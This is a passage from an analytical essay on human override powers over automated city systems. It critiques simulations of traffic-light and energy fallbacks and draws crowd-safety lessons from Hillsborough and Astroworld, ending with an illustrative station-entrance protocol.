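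In the second example, a community centre's software turns the heating down at 8 p.m., although older visitors stay until 10 p.m. Staff tell the system that the room is occupied, and the heating stays on. This removes two hours of discomfort and uses 77 kilowatt-hours more, an increase of 1.1 per cent. Of the three examples, this is the closest to a disagreement between a person and a machine, because the staff know about visitors the schedule doesn't account for. It is also an easy case, because a mistaken override would waste only a little energy.

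The third simulation, the most relevant to crowds, models traffic lights on a four-by-four grid of streets. An adaptive controller changes the lights to keep vehicles moving. The override triggers when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive places exceeds 60 seconds, or when buses become too irregular. The fallback then runs the lights on a fixed timetable, with a walk signal in every cycle and priority for buses on certain routes.

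| Measure | Adaptive controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait (seconds) | 90.4 | 55.9 |
| Mean pedestrian wait (seconds) | 102.8 | 54.6 |
| Median vehicle delay (seconds) | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Mean vehicle delay (seconds) | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| Mean deviation from the planned gap between buses (minutes) | 1.59 | 0.87 |

On average, each pedestrian saves 48.2 seconds and each vehicle loses 6.0. If every vehicle carries one person, total waiting time falls as long as there are fewer than about eight vehicles per pedestrian. Mushkani doesn't report how many of each there were, but few city centres would come near that ratio.

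But the improvement is largely built into the design, because the fallback limits pedestrian red lights to 60 seconds, the same figure as the trigger, while the adaptive controller has no such limit. The simulated mean wait of 54.6 seconds is also oddly long, since somebody who arrives at a random moment during a 60-second red light waits 30 seconds on average. The pedestrians may have crossed more than one road, or the fallback may have run for only part of the time. Mushkani doesn't explain the difference.

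Shorter red lights could reduce crowding. If one person a second arrives at a street corner of 30 square metres, a 60-second red light gathers 60 people there, or 2 per square metre, and a 120-second one gathers 4 per square metre. But a fixed timetable also lets people cross when the opposite pavement is already full. The simulation didn't measure crowd density, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

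All the data are synthetic, and each result comes from a single set of simulated conditions, without a margin of error. City staff and community organisations helped choose what to monitor, but they endorsed none of the thresholds. The simulations also leave out the decision to pause, so no official hesitates, refuses or is out of reach. They compare two ways of running the equipment and show that the fallbacks treat pedestrians and protected customers better than the original controllers did. A city that prefers the results of the fixed timetable could use it all the time. The power to pause is worth having when the main system is usually better than the fallback but occasionally much worse, and Mushkani did not test such a case.

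Mushkani also gives a short proof that a fallback keeps the disparity ratio below its cap over a whole period, but Mushkani assumes that the fallback does so at every moment. That assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the step from every moment to the whole period can fail. Suppose protected customers want 100 units of electricity in the afternoon and lose 50, while the others want 10 and lose 5. In the evening, the protected customers want 10 and lose 1, while the others want 100 and lose 10. Both groups lose the same share each time, so the ratio is always 1. Over the day, though, the protected customers lose 51 of 110 units and the others lose 15 of 110, a ratio of 3.4. The conclusion holds if the two groups' demand rises and falls together.

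### When the engineer and the city disagree

The three levels have different time limits, but Mushkani doesn't rank them. Suppose an engineer stops the adaptive traffic lights outside a stadium at 9 p.m. because a sensor looks faulty. The city official believes the fixed timetable is making the queue on the pavement longer and wants the adaptive lights back. Both are acting within the proposal, which has no rule for whose decision stands. Letting the higher level prevail could mean overruling the engineer, who may be the only one of them who can see the street.

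The algorithm also leaves the end of a pause undefined. It starts a timer but has no step for when the time runs out. If the software resumed by itself after four hours, a suspect system that an operator stopped at 6 p.m. would be back in control at 10 p.m., perhaps just as a concert was ending. A safer rule would keep the fallback running until somebody with authority had checked the system and restarted it.

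The longer pauses are useful mainly between events. A crowd can become dangerous within minutes, so only the operator stop is quick enough during an event. A civic board could still bar a stadium from using a counter that had missed a dangerous crowd until the vendor retested it. At the 52-day Magh Mela, a 30-day hold would last more than half the festival, so the board would need to be confident that the fallback could cope with the main bathing days.

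A city also needs a practical way to pause software it doesn't own. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points to procurement contracts, in which a city can specify the permitted uses, its audit rights and the documents a vendor must supply. The same contract could require a working off switch, a tested fallback and access to the logs.

### Hillsborough: an opened gate and an open tunnel

Traffic lights have an obvious fallback, because engineers ran them on fixed timetables long before adaptive software existed. The safe state of an entrance gate is harder to identify, because opening or shutting it can move the danger to the other side. At Hillsborough on 15 April 1989, the police faced a crush on one side of a gate and a crowded terrace on the other. The crush that followed on the terrace killed 97 Liverpool supporters, according to *From the Hillsborough disaster to the new investigations*,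 part of a report by the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales.

The supporters who died were in two central standing enclosures, called pens, behind one goal. The Hillsborough Independent Panel's *Hillsborough Report 2012* (2012) describes how a tunnel under the stand led into these pens, which had fences at the sides, a high fence in front and a small locked gate. The outer pens still had plenty of room.

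*Hillsborough Taylor Interim Report 1989*, by the judge who led the public inquiry (Taylor, 1989), describes an early advisory system at the stadium. A computer counted people through the turnstiles and displayed a warning when a section came within 15 per cent of its capacity. The terrace held 10,100, so the warning was due at about 8,585. The club's count reached only 7,038, because more than 2,000 people came in through a gate with no counter and one turnstile's counter was faulty. The computer also treated the terrace as a single area, so it could not have detected two full pens between half-empty ones. By 2.50 p.m. the central pens were already above the official guide's maximum of 5.4 people per square metre.

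Outside, more than 5,000 people had packed into the space in front of the turnstiles. At 2.47 p.m. the police superintendent there radioed the control room and asked it to open the exit gates. He asked again, then warned that somebody would be killed. The match commander eventually gave the order. Exit Gate C opened at 2.52 p.m., and about 2,000 people walked through it in five minutes, or 400 a minute. The seven turnstiles for the terrace were letting in about 70 a minute at their slowest. Many of the newcomers took the most obvious route, through the tunnel and into the full pens.

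Taylor concluded that by then the police had no alternative to opening the gates, and that the superintendent was right to ask. The worst mistake was leaving the tunnel open. A few officers standing across its entrance could have sent people to the outer pens, and Taylor believed this would still have prevented the disaster. The commander had about five minutes to arrange this between the first request to open the gates and their opening.

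Later investigators doubt that the commander's order opened the gate. IOPC's *The second opening of Gate C* reports that nobody directly involved remembers hearing it. A steward opened the gate. A sergeant outside had been planning to let small groups through in a controlled way but had told almost nobody. The commander did not know of this plan, and the officers near the tunnel did not know that a gate was about to open. A rule about who could give the order would have helped little without a duty to warn the people on the other side of the gate.

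Another exit gate, Gate A, opened within minutes of Gate C. IOPC's *The events of 15 April 1989* found that police controlled this opening tightly and that it caused no problems. According to Taylor, the control room had alerted reserve officers to watch the people coming in. This precaution worked, but the commander had taken it because he feared a different danger, that supporters without tickets would run onto the pitch.

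Taylor found that officers had closed the tunnel at the same fixture in 1988, but the closure did not appear in the notes from that match or in the plan for 1989. IOPC's *Evidence given by senior officers at the Taylor Inquiry* describes a chief superintendent who told an internal meeting that senior officers knew of the tunnel closure as a contingency, but later told the inquiry that he did not recall closing it in 1988. Liverpool FC's *The panel's report in full* says that at a semi-final in 1981, police relieved a crush at the turnstiles by opening a gate, which moved the crush onto the terraces and injured many people. The written plan included neither the fallback that had worked in 1988 nor the record of what happened without one in 1981.

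The police policy on delaying kick-off made matters worse. It allowed a delay only for a major outside cause, such as fog or a motorway jam. The commander kept to this policy at about 2.30 p.m., and the control room later rejected a constable's request for a delay. Taylor thought that a delay, together with better control of the people arriving, would probably have made it unnecessary to open the gates. Delaying a match does little harm and is easy to announce, but the policy ruled it out early on and left the police with a drastic measure later.

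The other rule required a senior officer's consent before anyone opened the small gates between the pens and the pitch. One constable saw the crush, radioed for permission and got no reply, so he opened a gate himself. Another hesitated because he expected a reprimand if he was wrong. A rule that requires permission must also cover what to do when nobody answers. The Right-to-Override has the same problem because it permits only fallbacks validated in advance and, followed strictly, would have barred the constable from opening the gate.

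Inquests decided in 2016 that the Hillsborough victims had been unlawfully killed, as the IOPC's *New Hillsborough report* (2025) notes. A court acquitted the match commander of 95 counts of gross negligence manslaughter in a 2019 retrial, according to the IOPC's *About the Hillsborough investigations*.

### Fallback states for a crowd

Hillsborough suggests that a fallback for a crowd has to cover where people will go next and have staff ready there. The table below applies this to four kinds of system. The fallbacks are suggestions that a venue would have to test.

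| What somebody pauses | What happens if nothing replaces it | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Density alerts | Operators may take the silence for safety | Screens show that alerts are off, and stewards report every few minutes |
| An automatic entrance gate | The gate stays open or shut whatever happens on either side | Stewards admit small groups after checking by radio that there is room inside |
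| Pedestrian signals | A pavement may fill while people wait | Lights run on a fixed timetable, and officers hold people back if the far side is full |
| Automatic announcements | The crowd hears nothing, or keeps acting on the last message | Staff read out wording that everyone agreed beforehand |

Pausing an advisory system stops no equipment, but it can leave too few people to watch the cameras if the control room has reduced its staff because the software monitors the feeds. The fallback then depends on a duty roster drawn up weeks earlier.

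### Who can stop a concert

Concert organisers have addressed a similar problem with the "show stop", in which named people halt a performance so that staff can help those in danger or start an evacuation. The tour manager Steve Allen devised the procedure with the band Oasis, according to Live Design's *Crowd Safety For Touring Professionals*.

Pollstar's *‘There’s Demonstrated Need For Straightforward Practices To Stop A Show’*, an interview with the security adviser Mark Hamilton, describes a procedure for stopping a concert. The venue appoints a Showstop manager and the performer appoints a representative, and the two meet before the concert. If the manager wants to stop the show, the representative walks on stage and tells the performer why. The performer stops and, if possible, speaks to the audience, who are more likely to listen to the star than to a stranger.

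Hamilton says nobody died at any of the many shows he and Allen have stopped. But he was promoting their training course, which more than 260 people had taken, and nobody can know how those shows would have ended if they had continued. He also says, more informatively, that in 2025 a colleague on an Oasis tour was still meeting venue teams who had never considered who would stop the show.

A crush during Travis Scott's performance at the Astroworld festival in Houston on 5 November 2021 killed ten people. Under the festival's plan, only the executive producer and the festival director had the authority to stop the show, according to CNN (2021). The Houston Chronicle (2021) describes another route, in which an incident commander could have the power diverted from the show if lives were in "immediate danger".

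The Texas Tribune's *Someone's going to end up dead* (2023) reconstructs the evening of the Astroworld festival from police records. A minute before Travis Scott came on stage, a festival coordinator in the command centre texted a security manager that there was panic in people's eyes. The coordinator later wrote, "I would pull the plug but that's just me." At 9.25 p.m. the director in the production trailer passed on a camera operator's report that people were dying. Police said the promoter agreed at 9.38 p.m. to end the show early. Scott left the stage 35 minutes later, at 10.13 p.m.

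Part of the delay seems to have come from the ambiguity of the word "early". A member of Scott's team told police that his instruction was to finish after a guest appearance by the rapper Drake, and he thought the reason was a curfew. When a security executive asked for the show to end at 10 p.m., Scott's representatives answered that Drake had three more songs. Two backstage workers said they heard Scott being told through his earpiece that people had died, but he told police that he found out after the show. He also said that in a drastic situation "someone would have to come hit the button or pull the plug", but staff were waiting for the performance to end. A grand jury declined to indict him or five others.

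Astroworld's 56-page safety plan covered tornadoes, earthquakes and bomb threats but did not mention a dangerous crowd surge, according to Michigan Public's *Astroworld's safety plan called for deceased to be referred to as 'smurfs'* (2021). It therefore named the people who could stop the show but not the signs in the crowd that should lead them to do so. In Houston Landing's *Houston police Astroworld report contains 1266 pages but no blame for tragedy*, the crowd-safety expert Paul Wertheimer says that even after the police report, nobody really knows who said what to whom or what the protocols for stopping the show were.

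Texas Task Force on Concert Safety (2022), an official review, recommended that organisers put clear triggers for pausing a show in their permit applications. A joint command group would agree on the triggers in advance. A production representative with the authority to stop the show would stay on site throughout. In Britain, *Planning for incidents and emergencies*, guidance updated in January 2026 by the workplace safety regulator, HSE, asks organisers to identify who can stop the show, who will talk to the performer and who will talk to the audience. They should agree the wording of announcements and brief the performer's management beforehand. They may restart only after they have consulted the emergency services and others on site, and staff are back in position.

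HSE's guidance also puts all event staff under police command if the emergency services declare a major incident. The police may take over just one part of a site and leave the rest to the organiser. The rule doesn't cover the minutes before anyone declares an incident, when the police at Hillsborough were deciding about the kick-off and the gates. It might have helped more at Astroworld, where Scott performed for another 37 minutes after police and fire officials had declared a "mass casualty event", according to The Texas Tribune. HSE sets no density or time limit for a show stop, so each organiser has to choose its own.

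### An example protocol for a station entrance

The following protocol is an untested illustration, and each station would have to set its own numbers. It assumes an entrance with a ticket hall inside and a forecourt outside. Software measures crowd density in both and controls how fast the entrance gates let people in.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The station commander decides how many people may enter. The operator, or any steward at the gate, may pause the software and start the fallback at once without permission. If the police declare a major incident, the police commander takes over. |
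| Trigger | Any one of these is enough: 4 people per square metre in any marked area of 25 square metres, inside or outside; a steward's report that people can't move freely; no new picture from a camera for 60 seconds. |
| Time limit | The operator answers an alert within 30 seconds. If there is no answer, the alert goes straight to the stewards and the commander. The commander confirms, changes or ends the fallback within 60 seconds of its start. |
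| Fallback state | Automatic gate control is off and all exits stay open. Stewards admit groups of 50, each after a colleague inside has confirmed that there is room. Other stewards hold new arrivals at a line 50 metres away. |
| Disagreement | The fallback continues until the commander decides. Nobody shuts the entrance completely or opens it wide until staff on the other side are ready. If they don't answer and lives are in danger, the person at the gate decides. |
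| Escalation | If the commander doesn't answer in 60 seconds, the deputy decides. After another 30 seconds without an answer, the operator does. |
| Restart | The software never restarts by itself. The commander restarts it after a hand count has matched its reading. After four hours, the city's safety officer must approve any further pause. |
| Log | The system records each reading with its time and area, and each order with its author, including dismissed alerts and refused requests. The station keeps the log for three years, or until any inquiry ends. |
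| Review | The station, the police and the vendor meet within seven days of every use and every near miss. The station publishes a summary each year. |

Suppose the display shows 3.2 people per square metre in the ticket hall, but a steward there radios that people are stuck. The operator thinks the steward is exaggerating. Under the protocol, the steward's report is enough to start the fallback, even while the operator disagrees. The commander then has a minute to look at the pictures and ask which part of the hall the steward means.

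Suppose also that the steward is right. There are 800 people in the 200-square-metre hall, or 4 per square metre. Each minute, 300 people arrive outside and 200 leave the hall for the platforms. If the stewards admit groups of 50 every 20 seconds, 150 people enter each minute, and the hall falls to 3 per square metre in four minutes. The 500-square-metre forecourt starts with 600 people and gains 150 a minute, so it would reach 4 per square metre in a little over nine minutes. The commander has that long to send new arrivals to another entrance. If the stewards had shut the gate completely, the commander would have had less than five minutes.

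The fallback needs perhaps eight stewards: two at the gate, two inside and four at the outer line. If the station has only three on duty that evening, the commander can't run the fallback and should limit admissions before the crowd arrives.
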